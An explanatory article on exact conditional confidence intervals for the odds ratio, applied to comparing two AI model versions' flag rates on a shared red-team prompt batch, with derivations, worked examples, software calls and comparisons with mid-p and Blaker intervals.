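# Exact conditional confidence intervals for the odds ratio when two model versions are compared on one red-team batch

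## The comparison, the data and the odds ratio

An exact conditional confidence interval for an odds ratio is a way to compare two proportions, with a guarantee that holds even when the counts are small. Ronald Fisher worked on the underlying problem in the 1930s, and statisticians still have no agreed solution. AI developers face this problem whenever they ask whether a new version of a model gives harmful answers less often than the version it replaces.

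Developers usually compare the safety of model versions through red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to see where it misbehaves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term broadly to include adversarial testing and jailbreaking (wording or disguising a request so that the model complies when it should refuse). Red teaming used to be mostly qualitative, and testers wanted to know which attacks worked and why. Increasingly, it produces an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeeded. Developers use that rate to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a fix worked.

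In the simplest version of the exercise, the developer uses a red-team batch, a fixed set of adversarial prompts whose size is settled before any output is seen. The model answers each prompt once, and a judge reads each answer alongside its prompt and marks it as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a program that searches for certain phrases. An output marked as harmful is a flagged output, and a version's flag rate is the share of its outputs that are flagged. Sampling several answers per prompt and counting the prompt as broken if any of them is harmful would measure a different quantity, usually a larger one, so the same rule must apply to both versions.

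Policy determines what counts as harmful, and it can be strict. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case from its own testing in which the model declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. The judge flagged such answers for their procedural detail even where they discouraged drug use. A judge can also be wrong, which is a separate problem from the arithmetic of the counts.

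### Why developers rerun the same batch

A flag rate depends on both the prompts and the model. A batch of crude requests will produce few flags from almost any recent system, while a batch of polished jailbreaks may produce many. If the old and new versions were tested on different batches, a lower flag rate could be due to a safer model or an easier batch. Developers therefore reuse most of their prompts from release to release. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, mentions new policy areas and fresh wording for only "a small subset of prompts" since the previous model.

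Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a current example of the comparison. Anthropic tested single prompts across 16 policy areas and seven languages and recorded the share of harmless responses. Without a system prompt (instructions a product adds before the user's message), the rate was 94.67% (± 0.73) for Fable 5.1 and 96.94% (± 0.21) for its predecessor, Fable 5. The harmful rates were therefore 5.33% for Fable 5.1 and 3.06% for Fable 5.

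Each version's published rate has a margin, but the table's caption does not define these margins, and there is none for the change between versions, which is what readers want to know about. If both are 95% margins from independent samples, the square root of the sum of their squares gives a margin of 0.76 percentage points for the rise of 2.27 points. But two versions that answer the same prompts may not be independent samples. The margins are also oddly unequal for such similar rates. If both came from the textbook formula for a proportion, Fable 5's rate would be based on about seven times as many outputs as Fable 5.1's.

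The same pair of models shows how a comparison can mislead when the older model isn't rerun. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gave Fable 5 a harmless rate of 98.51% on the claude.ai chat application, and the September card gave the same model 99.54%. Both cards attribute such shifts to routine evaluation updates. Fable 5's rate without a system prompt was 96.94% in both cards, so the change was probably in the chat application's set-up rather than the test prompts. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on the chat application in September. Compared with Fable 5's July figure, it seems to have cut harmful output by two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.47%. Compared with Fable 5's September figure, which comes from the same test, its rate is almost the same.

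### Three ways to measure the change

The judge flags an output of the old version with probability p₀ and an output of the new version with probability p₁. The observed flag rates estimate these probabilities. Three common ways to compare them are the difference p₁ − p₀, the rate ratio p₁/p₀, and the odds ratio.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A flag rate of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one flagged output for every four unflagged ones. The odds ratio divides the new version's odds by the old version's:

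ψ = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A value of ψ under 1 favours the new version, a value of 1 means no change, and a value over 1 means the new version is worse. ψ is the batch-wide odds ratio because it comes from the flag rates with all prompts pooled. The published rates for Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 give an odds ratio of about 1.78 and a rate ratio of about 1.74.

The odds ratio and the rate ratio are close here because harm was rare in both models. The odds ratio equals the rate ratio multiplied by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁), and this factor is nearly 1 when both rates are small. When attacks often succeed, the factor is not close to 1, and it always moves the odds ratio further from 1 than the rate ratio. The table below shows both ratios for a new version that halves the flag rate, at four starting rates.

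| Old flag rate | New flag rate | Difference (points) | Rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | −1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 5% | −5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 25% | −25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 45% | −45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

In the first row, mistaking the odds ratio for a rate ratio would do no harm. In the third, where half the attacks on the old version succeed, the same mistake would lead a reader to think that the new version had removed two thirds of the harmful outputs when it had removed half. Similarly, if the old version's flag rate is 50%, an odds ratio of 0.5 means that the new version's rate is 33%, not the 25% that a halving would give.

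Most people find odds harder to picture than percentages. The difference between the two versions' harmful-answer rates is easier to understand and closer to what matters in deployment, since it converts directly into harmful answers per thousand attacks. It is also more informative when both counts are zero. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, point out that two zero counts can be likely whether the true ratio is 100 or 1/100, as long as both rates are tiny. A batch with no flagged answers from either version therefore can't narrow down the ratio, but it does show that the difference is small.

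A more technical complaint about the rate ratio is that its size depends on which outcome one counts. Fay and Hunsberger illustrate this with a trial of an antibiotic against a parasitic worm. After a year, 67 of 69 treated patients had cleared the parasite, against 10 of 63 untreated ones. Treatment looks about 6 times better if one counts cures and about 29 times better if one counts failures. Similarly, the rate ratio in the Claude data is 1.74 for harmful responses and 0.98 for harmless ones, and a developer could choose to report either number. The odds ratio avoids this ambiguity because switching the outcome only inverts it, from 1.78 for harmful responses to 1/1.78, or 0.56, for harmless ones.

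The main reason to use the odds ratio for small batches is that it makes an exact interval possible. If the two samples are independent and we fix the total number of flags across both versions, the probability of each way of dividing those flags between the versions depends only on the odds ratio. Neither the difference nor the rate ratio has this property. An exact interval seems worth the less intuitive scale, as long as the developer prints the two flag rates next to the odds ratio.

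### Confidence intervals and the word "exact"

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and a different batch of similar prompts would have given different counts, so an observed odds ratio is only an estimate of ψ. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data by a fixed procedure, that shows how far off the estimate may be. The procedure's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated use. If a developer repeated the whole comparison many times with a 95% procedure, about 95 of every 100 intervals should contain ψ. The 95% describes the procedure and is not the probability that ψ lies in any one computed interval, though people very often read it that way.

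Simulation can check whether a procedure achieves its stated coverage, because the true value is known. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) does this for the standard error bar in model evaluation, which relies on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve). In simulated tests of a single model with 100 questions each, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only about 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at the extremes. If a model gets every question right, the estimated spread is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which implies certainty. Red-team counts for a well-behaved model are near that extreme. Anthropic reports a 100% harmless rate on child-safety prompts for several models, with no margin of error for any of them.

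An exact interval is meant to avoid this, but Fay and Hunsberger count at least four meanings of "exact" in the literature. Some writers use it for any method that avoids large-sample approximations. Others require the error rate to equal the nominal rate precisely, which with counts is possible only by adding a random draw to the procedure. Fay and Hunsberger reserve it for guaranteed validity, which is the useful sense for a safety comparison. In this sense, an exact 95% interval has coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true flag rates are. Its coverage may well be higher, because counts are whole numbers and no procedure without added randomness can have coverage of precisely 95% at every possible true value. An exact interval therefore tends to be too wide rather than too narrow.

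That definition is hard to satisfy because the guarantee must hold whatever the true flag rates are. The developer wants to learn one number, ψ, but the statistical model has two unknowns. An odds ratio of 0.5 is compatible with flag rates of 2% and 1%, and also with 50% and 33%, but these pairs produce very different counts from 200 prompts. The general level of harm is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that is of no interest in itself but affects the probability of the data. Approximate methods plug in an estimate of it, which loses the guarantee. An exact method must either eliminate the nuisance parameter or allow for every value it could take. Conditioning on the total number of flags eliminates it.

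### A worked example: 200 prompts, two versions

Suppose a developer collects one output from each version for every prompt in a red-team batch of 200. The judge flags 18 outputs from the old version and 8 from the new one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| New version | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The flag rates are 9% and 4%. The observed odds ratio is (8/192) ÷ (18/182), or 0.42, and the rate ratio is 0.44. The table is unmatched, as it would be for a trial with 200 patients in one arm and 200 different patients in the other. It counts 400 outputs and does not record which prompt each one answered.

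Because both versions answered the same 200 prompts, the developer also knows which versions the judge flagged on each prompt. The judge flagged both versions on 6 prompts, only the old version on 12, only the new version on 2, and neither on the remaining 180. Sorting prompts instead of outputs gives the matched table.

| | New version flagged | New version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
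| Old version flagged | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Old version not flagged | 2 | 180 | 182 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The row and column totals of the matched table give the unmatched table, but the unmatched table is not enough to reconstruct the matched one. Given only 18 flags and 8 flags, the number of prompts that defeated both versions could be anything from 0 to 8. If it were 8, every prompt that broke the new version would also have broken the old one, and the four cells would be 8, 10, 0 and 182. If it were 0, the versions would have failed on entirely separate prompts, and the cells would be 0, 18, 8 and 174. Nine matched tables fit these totals, and they differ in how much the two versions' failures overlap, which affects how far the counts can be trusted. To identify which of the nine occurred, the developer has to keep the judge's verdict on every prompt for both versions, because a published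 pair of flag rates gives only the totals.

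## Deriving and computing the interval from the total number of flags

The total-flags interval starts from the number of flagged outputs for each version. Let n be the number of outputs the developer collects from the new version, and let X be the number of those that the judge flags. Let m and Y be the corresponding numbers for the old version. The numbers n and m are equal when both versions answer the whole batch, but separate letters make the algebra easier to follow and allow for a few lost outputs.

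The derivation assumes that the judge flags each output of the new version with the same probability p₁ and each output of the old version with the same probability p₀, and that all verdicts are independent. X and Y are then independent binomial counts. These assumptions are less plausible when both versions are tested on the same batch of related prompts, but the classical interval requires them.

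### Cancelling the general level of harm

The binomial formula gives the probability of x flags among n outputs as C(n, x) p₁ˣ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x outputs from n. Because the two counts are independent, their joint probability is the product of two such terms:

P(X = x, Y = y) = C(n, x) p₁ˣ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ × C(m, y) p₀ʸ (1 − p₀)ᵐ⁻ʸ

The next step is to rewrite the probabilities as odds. Let ω be the old version's odds, p₀/(1 − p₀). By the definition of the odds ratio, the new version's odds are ψω. Taking (1 − p₁)ⁿ and (1 − p₀)ᵐ outside leaves only powers of the odds:

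P(X = x, Y = y) = C(n, x) C(m, y) (1 − p₁)ⁿ (1 − p₀)ᵐ (ψω)ˣ ωʸ

Now fix the total number of flags at t, so that y = t − x. The powers of ω combine into ωˣ × ωᵗ⁻ˣ = ωᵗ, and x drops out of them:

P(X = x, X + Y = t) = C(n, x) C(m, t − x) ψˣ × [(1 − p₁)ⁿ (1 − p₀)ᵐ ωᵗ]

Nothing in the square bracket depends on x, so the bracket is the same for every way of dividing the t flags between the versions. The probability of the total itself is the sum of this expression over all possible divisions, and it contains the same bracket as a common factor. Dividing the one by the other cancels it:

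P(X = x | t) = C(n, x) C(m, t − x) ψˣ ÷ Σₖ C(n, k) C(m, t − k) ψᵏ

Once the total number of flags is fixed, the only unknown is the odds ratio ψ. Among batches with 26 flags in total, the split between the versions has nearly the same distribution whether the flag rates are 2% and 1% or 50% and 33%, because both pairs have an odds ratio of about 0.5. A total of 26 would be far less likely under the second pair, but that doesn't affect the distribution of the split given the total.

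The sum runs over every possible value of X, the new version's flag count. X cannot exceed n or t, and it cannot fall below t − m because the old version can have at most m flags. The possible values (the support) therefore run from max(0, t − m) to min(n, t). With 26 flags in total and 200 outputs per version, they are the whole numbers from 0 to 26.

This is Fisher's noncentral hypergeometric distribution. Wallenius's distribution has the same name but describes items drawn one at a time in competition with each other, so anyone using a software routine should check which one it implements. When ψ = 1, the factor ψˣ equals 1 and the distribution reduces to the ordinary hypergeometric, which describes t flags falling at random on n + m outputs, regardless of which version wrote them.

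Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, reached the result through a study of convicted criminals' twins. Of 13 identical twins, 10 had also been convicted, compared with 2 of 17 fraternal twins. Fisher proposed to "blot out the contents of the table" and keep only the row and column totals, on the view that these totals alone carry no information about whether the two rates differ. There were 13 ways to fill in the table with those totals. If the two conviction rates were equal, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one would be 3,095 in 6,653,325, or about 1 in 2,150. This calculation is now called Fisher's exact test. Fisher then allowed the two rates to differ, which added the factor ψˣ, and asked which values of ψ the data could rule out.

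### The estimate, and why the tails move one way

The conditional maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of ψ that makes the observed split most probable, given the total. The derivative of ln P(X = x | t) with respect to ln ψ is x − E(X), where E(X) is the conditional mean of X at that ψ. The estimate is therefore the ψ at which the expected number of flags for the new version equals the number observed.

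The conditional estimate differs somewhat from the sample odds ratio, which is the cross-product ratio of the four cells. *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, by Breslow and Day, gives a very small table whose sample odds ratio is 0.667 and whose conditional estimate is 0.707. For Fisher's twin data, the sample odds ratio is 25 and the conditional estimate is 21.3. In both cases the conditional estimate is closer to 1, and the difference shrinks as the counts grow. This difference explains why software often prints an odds ratio that a reader can't reproduce by hand.

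The interval depends on the probabilities in the two tails of the distribution. A larger ψ gives more weight to high values of X, so it should raise the probability of x or more flags and lower the probability of x or fewer. Fisher stated that the tail probability "rises uniformly" as ψ moves in the relevant direction. The proof takes one line. The logarithm of P(X ≥ x) is the log of a partial sum minus the log of the full sum, and its derivative with respect to ln ψ is

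E(X | X ≥ x) − E(X)

The first term is the average of X over values of at least x, and the second is its average over all possible values. The difference is positive unless x is the lowest possible value, in which case P(X ≥ x) is 1 for every ψ. The same argument shows that P(X ≤ x) falls as ψ rises. Each tail probability therefore takes any given value at only one ψ, so each limit has a single solution.

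### Turning tail probabilities into limits

A confidence interval collects the values of ψ that the data do not contradict. Suppose someone proposes a very small ψ, meaning that the new version is far safer than the old one. If the proposal were true, a count as high as the observed x would be surprising. The lower limit is the ψ at which the surprise reaches a set threshold, and the upper limit comes from the same reasoning in the other direction. For a 95% interval that divides the allowed error equally:

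- the lower limit is the ψ for which P(X ≥ x | t) = 0.025;
- the upper limit is the ψ for which P(X ≤ x | t) = 0.025.

The upper tail gives the lower limit, so it is easy to swap the tails by mistake. If x is the lowest value in the support, the lower limit is 0, and if x is the highest, the upper limit is infinite.

In *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies* (1956), Cornfield gave both equations for two binomial samples and stated that the resulting interval contains the true value with probability at least 95%. This holds because the upper tail P(X ≥ x) grows with ψ, so if the lower limit is above the true ψ, P(X ≥ x) at the true ψ must be less than 0.025. Let c be the smallest count for which that is so. The lower limit is too high only when X ≥ c, which has probability below 0.025. By the same argument, the upper limit is too low with probability below 0.025, so for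 any given total the interval misses the true value less than 5% of the time.

The developer didn't fix the total in advance, and another run of the comparison might produce 22 flags, or 31. The overall coverage is still at least 95%, because it is an average of the coverage at each possible total, weighted by how often that total occurs, and the coverage at every total is at least 95%. The unknown general level of harm changes the weights but cannot bring the average below 95%. This argument does not require Fisher's more contentious claim that the totals carry no information about ψ.

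Cornfield also made explicit that Fisher's exact test, with 2.5% in each tail, rejects "no change" exactly when the 95% interval excludes 1. Fisher had already computed one-sided limits in this way. At the 5% level, he used the twin data to rule out odds of conviction among identical twins less than about 3.5 times those among fraternal twins. StatsDirect's *Confidence Interval for 2 by 2 Odds* gives a two-sided 95% interval of 2.75 to 301 for the same data. The lower limit is smaller than Fisher's because the two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in that tail.

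Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, thought the exact equations took too much work for all but very small tables, and spent much of the paper on an approximation. In the test case, 3 of 63 doctors with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 11 of 43 doctors without it. The approximate limits were 0.030 and 0.623. When Cornfield put them back into the exact equations, the tail probabilities were 3.8% and 2.4% instead of 2.5% each. Solving the exact equations for the same counts gives limits of about 0.025 and 0.615, so the approximation was good even with counts this small.

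*Exact inference for categorical data* (Agresti, 2001) uses the name "Cornfield" for the exact interval, whereas Breslow and Day's "Cornfield's limits" are approximate. A report that cites Cornfield without specifying which interval was used is ambiguous.

### Eight outputs by hand

A comparison small enough for pencil and paper makes the equations concrete. Suppose each version gives four outputs, and the judge flags three from the old version and one from the new. Then n = m = 4, t = 4 and x = 1. The new version could have had anywhere from 0 to 4 of the four flags. The weights C(4, x) C(4, 4 − x) for these possibilities are 1, 16, 36, 16 and 1. Multiplying each by the matching power of ψ and adding them up gives the denominator:

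D = 1 + 16ψ + 36ψ² + 16ψ³ + ψ⁴

For the lower limit, the probability of one or more flags must be 0.025. The probability of no flags, 1/D, must then be 0.975, so D = 1/0.975 = 1.02564. Subtracting 1 leaves 16ψ + 36ψ² + 16ψ³ + ψ⁴ = 0.02564. Since ψ is tiny, the first term accounts for nearly all of the left side, and ψ is very close to 0.02564/16. Solving the full equation gives ψ = 0.0016.

For the upper limit, the probability of zero or one flag must be 0.025. The equation is (1 + 16ψ)/D = 0.025, which rearranges to

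ψ⁴ + 16ψ³ + 36ψ² − 624ψ − 39 = 0

The left side is −679 at ψ = 4 and +366 at ψ = 5, so the solution lies between 4 and 5. Trying a few more values gives 4.72. The 95% interval for the odds ratio therefore runs from 0.0016 to 4.72.

The estimate comes from setting the mean equal to 1, which reduces to 3ψ⁴ + 32ψ³ + 36ψ² = 1 and gives ψ = 0.156. The sample odds ratio is (1/3) ÷ (3/1), or 0.111. The table below shows how the probabilities change as ψ goes from one limit to the other.

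| New version's flags | Weight | ψ = 0.0016 (lower limit) | ψ = 0.156 (estimate) | ψ = 1 (no change) | ψ = 4.72 (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9750 | 0.2255 | 0.0143 | 0.0003 |
| 1 (observed) | 16 | 0.0249 | 0.5630 | 0.2286 | 0.0247 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.0001 | 0.1977 | 0.5143 | 0.2622 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0000 | 0.0137 | 0.2286 | 0.5504 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0143 | 0.1625 |

In the lower-limit column, the entries from the observed row down sum to 0.025, as do the entries from the observed row up in the upper-limit column. At ψ = 1 the chance of one flag or fewer is 17/70, or 0.243, so these eight outputs give almost no reason to think the versions differ.

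The upper limit is nearly 3,000 times the lower one, which is about what one would expect with only four outputs per version. Agresti analyses the same four counts with the rows in the other order and reports an exact interval of 0.2 to 626. These limits are the reciprocals of 4.72 and 0.0016 because exchanging the versions inverts the odds ratio.

### The 200-prompt batch

For the running example, the judge flagged 8 of the new version's 200 outputs and 18 of the old version's 200, so t = 26 and x = 8. There are now 27 possible splits instead of five, and the binomial coefficients are enormous. Only their relative sizes matter, however, and each weight follows from the one before it. If w(x) stands for C(n, x) C(m, t − x), then

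w(x + 1) ÷ w(x) = (n − x)(t − x) ÷ [(x + 1)(m − t + x + 1)]

In the eight-output case this gives 4 × 4/(1 × 1) = 16 for the first step and 3 × 3/(2 × 2) = 2.25 for the second, which takes the weight from 16 to 36. In the 200-prompt batch the step from 8 flags to 9 multiplies the weight by 192 × 18/(9 × 183), or 2.098. One can set w(8) to 1 and work outwards in both directions. When ψ is not 1, each step up also multiplies the weight by ψ.

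At ψ = 1, the weights for 0 to 8 flags add up to 1.569 and all 27 weights add up to 47.46. If nothing had changed between versions, the new version would have had 8 or fewer of the 26 flags with probability 1.569/47.46 = 0.033. Doubling this to allow for a change in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.066.

To find each limit, we repeat the sum at other values of ψ until the relevant tail probability is 0.025. The probability of 8 or fewer flags is 0.033 at ψ = 1 and 0.019 at ψ = 1.1, and it reaches 0.025 at the upper limit, ψ = 1.051. The probability of 8 or more flags is 0.003 at ψ = 0.1 and 0.075 at ψ = 0.2, and it reaches 0.025 at the lower limit, ψ = 0.155.

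| Quantity | Result for 8 of 200 against 18 of 200 |
|---|---|
| Sample odds ratio | 0.421 |
| Conditional estimate | 0.422 |
| 95% total-flags interval | 0.155 to 1.051 |
| Two-sided p-value for ψ = 1 | 0.066 |

On these assumptions, the data are compatible with anything from an 85% cut in the odds of harm to a 5% increase. The flag rate fell from 9% to 4%, but the interval still includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no improvement. Most of the interval lies well below 1, so this result is not evidence that the versions are equally safe.

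The result is also borderline. If the judge had flagged seven of the new version's outputs instead of eight, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.037 and the whole interval would have been below 1. Reporting both limits is far more informative than reporting only whether the interval includes 1, because a single verdict out of 400 can change the latter.

### Software, table layout and rounding error

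Nobody needs to do these sums by hand any more. In R, a free statistics language, one line is enough:

```
fisher.test(matrix(c(8, 18, 192, 182), nrow = 2))
```

R fills a matrix column by column, so this puts the new version in the first row, the old version in the second, and flagged outputs in the first column. The manual page, the R Project's *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data*, notes that the printed odds ratio is the conditional estimate and not the sample ratio. An add-on package, exact2x2, gives the same kind of interval if the user asks for the "central" version:

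```
exact2x2(matrix(c(8, 18, 192, 182), nrow = 2), tsmethod = "central")
```

Without "central", the package uses a different two-sided method for unpaired data, according to the R Project's *Exact Conditional Tests for 2 by 2 Tables of Count Data*. `fisher.test` uses one convention for the p-value and another for the interval. Fay (2026), in *exact2x2*, shows a table with groups of 18 and 17 where the p-value is 0.044 but the interval includes 1. This conflict cannot arise when both versions have the same number of outputs, because the distribution at ψ = 1 is then symmetric and the two conventions give the same p-value.

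In Python, the scientific library SciPy has offered the calculation since its version 1.10:

```
from scipy.stats.contingency import odds_ratio
res = odds_ratio([[8, 192], [18, 182]], kind="conditional")
res.confidence_interval(confidence_level=0.95)
```

The "conditional" setting is the default. According to SciPy's documentation, `kind="sample"` makes the function return an interval based on a normal approximation on the log scale instead. The corresponding function in statsmodels, another Python library, offers only that approximation. In the running example, the approximate interval is 0.179 to 0.993, which excludes 1, unlike the exact interval. Reports should name the method next to the interval, because two analysts could each report "a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio" from the same 400 verdicts and disagree about whether the new version is better.

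#### Which cell goes where

Swapping the two rows, or the two columns, inverts the odds ratio. If the old version comes first, the running example's interval becomes 0.95 to 6.46, and a careless reader could conclude that the update made the model more dangerous. Swapping both rows and columns changes nothing. Transposing the table also changes nothing because, as Breslow and Day point out, the formula stays the same when the row and column totals exchange roles. SciPy's example, a trial of aspirin for preventing strokes, has the outcomes in rows and the treatments in columns, and the function handles it correctly. A simple safeguard is to calculate the sample odds ratio by hand and check that the software's estimate is on the same side of 1.

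Two other input mistakes produce plausible-looking output. One is entering the totals, 200 and 200, in place of the unflagged counts, which gives an estimate close to the rate ratio of 0.44 and a meaningless interval. The other is entering the matched table, with its cells of 6, 12, 2 and 180. The sample odds ratio of that table, 45, measures how strongly the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts and does not show which version is safer.

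#### How accurate the printed limits are

Software solves the tail equations iteratively and stops once the estimated error is within a tolerance. The R Project's *fisher.test.R* uses the default tolerance, which the project's *One Dimensional Root (Zero) Finding* gives as the fourth root of the machine's rounding error, or about 0.0001. For solutions above 1, the code searches for 1/ψ instead of ψ. An error of 0.0001 is harmless for limits like 0.155 and 1.051, but it matters a great deal when a limit is very large or very close to 0.

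For the table with three and one, the University of Chicago lecture notes *Exact Inference for Small Samples* print R's interval as 0.2117 to 621.93, but the correct upper limit is 626.24. R searched for the reciprocal of that limit, 0.001597, and stopped at 0.001608. That difference of about 0.00001 moves the limit by more than four. StatsDirect, whose code was checked against R 4.6.1, warns of the same problem and supplies a short R script that solves for ln ψ to a much finer tolerance. SciPy's stopping rule is also far stricter than R's. The exact2x2 package has a tolerance setting, but in Fay's example its central interval matches that of `fisher.test` to every printed digit, so it probably has the same error.

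Large batches can also cause numerical overflow. With 2,000 prompts, the largest binomial coefficient has about 600 digits, roughly twice the limit for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The R code avoids this by working with the logarithms of the weights and subtracting the largest logarithm before converting back. A new routine should do the same or use the recursion.

Even an established package can return a badly wrong limit. A user reported on GitHub that version 0.10.4 of a testing package for Julia gave an upper limit of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for a table where R gave 0.0896. When one count was changed from 192 to 191, the package gave 0.090. An error that large is easy to spot, but a smaller one might not be. The surest check is to substitute each limit into its tail equation and see whether the result is 0.025.

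## What the guarantee costs, and the alternatives

The total-flags interval for 8 flags against 18 only just includes 1. The evidence may be weak, but the interval is also wider than a 95% interval needs to be. Exact intervals usually are, because flag counts are whole numbers.

### Why coverage exceeds 95%

The eight-output comparison shows how this happens. If nothing has changed between the versions and there are four flags in total, the new version has none of them with probability 0.014 and at most one with probability 0.243, with no possible tail probability in between. The interval excludes 1 only when a tail probability is below 0.025, which happens only when the new version has 0 or 4 flags. Its error rate at ψ = 1 is therefore 2.9%, and its coverage is 97.1%.

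Larger counts make the steps in the error rate smaller but don't remove them. With 26 flags in total and 200 outputs per version, the interval excludes 1 if the new version has 7 or fewer flags, or 19 or more. When nothing has changed, this error occurs 2.4% of the time. Excluding 1 at 8 and 18 flags as well would raise the error rate to 6.6%. No rule that treats the two versions alike can have an error rate between those figures at this total.

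Conditioning on the total leaves fewer possible outcomes, so the attainable error rates are further apart. Four outputs per version allow 25 different pairs of counts, but at most five of them share the same total. Each total must meet the 95% standard separately, so error allowance unused at one total cannot be used at another. With four outputs per version, the interval can exclude 1 only when the total is 4, which happens at most 27% of the time when the versions are equally safe. Overall coverage at ψ = 1 is at least 99.2%.

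An unconditional method can use more of the allowed error rate. Suppose the developer only wants to know whether the new version is safer, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The conditional test supports that conclusion only if the old version has four flags and the new one has none, which happens in at most 0.4% of comparisons between equally safe versions. An unconditional rule could also conclude that the new version is safer when the old and new versions have 3 and 0 flags, or 4 and 1, and its error rate would still be at most 3.5%.

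Rare harm has a similar effect even in a large batch, because coarseness depends mostly on the number of flags. If the judge flags five of the old version's 200 outputs and none of the new version's, the exact interval runs from 0 to 1.08, and every other split of five flags also gives an interval that includes 1.

### How much width the guarantee adds

Agresti compared the exact conditional interval with two alternatives for two groups of 10, all at a nominal 95% level. The study drew 10,000 random pairs of true rates with an odds ratio above 1 and calculated each interval's coverage and expected length for every pair. One alternative was the usual large-sample interval, which takes the logarithm of the sample odds ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the results back. The squared standard error is the sum of the reciprocals of the four cell counts.

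The remaining method, mid-p, follows the exact calculation except that each tail probability includes only half the probability of the observed count. The limits are again the values of ψ at which the tail probabilities equal 0.025.

| | Exact | Large-sample | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| Minimum coverage | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.938 |
| Median expected length | 228 | 61 | 118 |

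The exact interval's coverage was at least 97% for every pair in the study, so the interval was always wider than its guarantee required. Mid-p coverage fell short by at most 1.2 percentage points. Comparing the intervals' lengths exaggerates the difference, since a small change in coverage can move the upper limit of an odds ratio a long way. On the log scale, the median lengths were 5.9 for exact, 5.1 for mid-p and 4.5 for large-sample.

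The large-sample interval did surprisingly well, but when a cell is empty it covers every possible odds ratio, even those the data clearly rule out. The exact method still gives one useful limit in that case. Zeros are common in red-team counts, so this problem matters more here than in Agresti's study, where the rates were spread from 0 to 1.

Agresti suggested that average coverage of at least 95% might be good enough, as long as coverage rarely falls more than about two percentage points below that. By this standard, mid-p is a sensible compromise. Agresti still preferred exact methods when someone must be able to rely on the bound, as in drug approval or a lawsuit. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) is stricter, and leaves mid-p out of its main comparison of tests on the grounds that non-exact tests often gain power by relaxing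 error control and that the acceptable amount of relaxation is subjective.

### Three answers from the same 400 verdicts

In the 200-prompt batch, the probability of exactly 8 flags at ψ = 1 is 0.021, and the probability of 8 or fewer is 0.033. Subtracting half the probability of the observed count, 8, from the probability of 8 or fewer gives 0.0225, and doubling that gives a two-sided mid-p value of 0.045. The mid-p interval excludes 1, as does the large-sample interval.

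| Method | 95% interval for ψ | Two-sided p-value | Coverage guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.155 to 1.051 | 0.066 | Yes |
| Mid-p | 0.169 to 0.982 | 0.045 | No |
| Large-sample | 0.179 to 0.993 | 0.048 | No |

The three intervals are close enough that the choice among them should not greatly change anyone's view of the new version. But a release rule based on whether the interval excludes 1 would give different verdicts depending on which interval is used. If a developer computes all three and publishes the most favourable, the error rate is unknown, so the developer must choose the method before seeing any counts.

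Researchers can easily choose the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data, without meaning to mislead anyone. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis used one-sided tests in the direction of each observed difference. This made the p-values too small, and the researchers replaced them with two-sided ones. Choosing the direction afterwards can double the error rate of a test at the 5% level, because a chance difference in either direction can then produce a false positive.

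### Why a p-value and its interval can disagree

A p-value for "no change" usually has to count surprising results in both directions, and there is more than one way to do this when the distribution is lopsided. Fay and Hunsberger illustrate the choices with 8 events among 14 people in one group and 1 among 7 in the other. Given nine events in total, the smaller group could have had from 0 to 7 of them. If the true odds ratio is 1, the probability that it had at most one is 0.078.

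- The central method doubles the smaller tail, which gives a p-value of 0.157.
- The minimum-likelihood method adds up every outcome no more probable than the observed one. An outcome of 5 events is exactly as probable as 1, so it counts, and the p-value is 0.159.
- Blaker's method adds the largest opposite tail that does not exceed the observed one. The tail from 5 upwards has probability 0.080, which is just too much, so only the tail from 6 upwards counts. The p-value is 0.087.

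All three are valid, and each has a confidence interval made up of the odds ratios that its p-value does not reject. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) explains that Blaker's interval always lies inside the central one. For tables with every row and column total equal to 10, Agresti and Min found that the minimum-likelihood interval was on average about 10% shorter than the central interval on the log scale.

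For the 200-prompt batch, Blaker's method and minimum likelihood both give an interval of 0.172 to 1.000. The upper limit is exactly 1 because the p-value jumps there. At ψ = 1, 18 flags for the new version is as extreme as 8, so both tails count and the p-value is 0.066. As soon as ψ rises above 1, 18 flags becomes more probable than 8 and no longer counts toward the p-value, which falls to 0.045.

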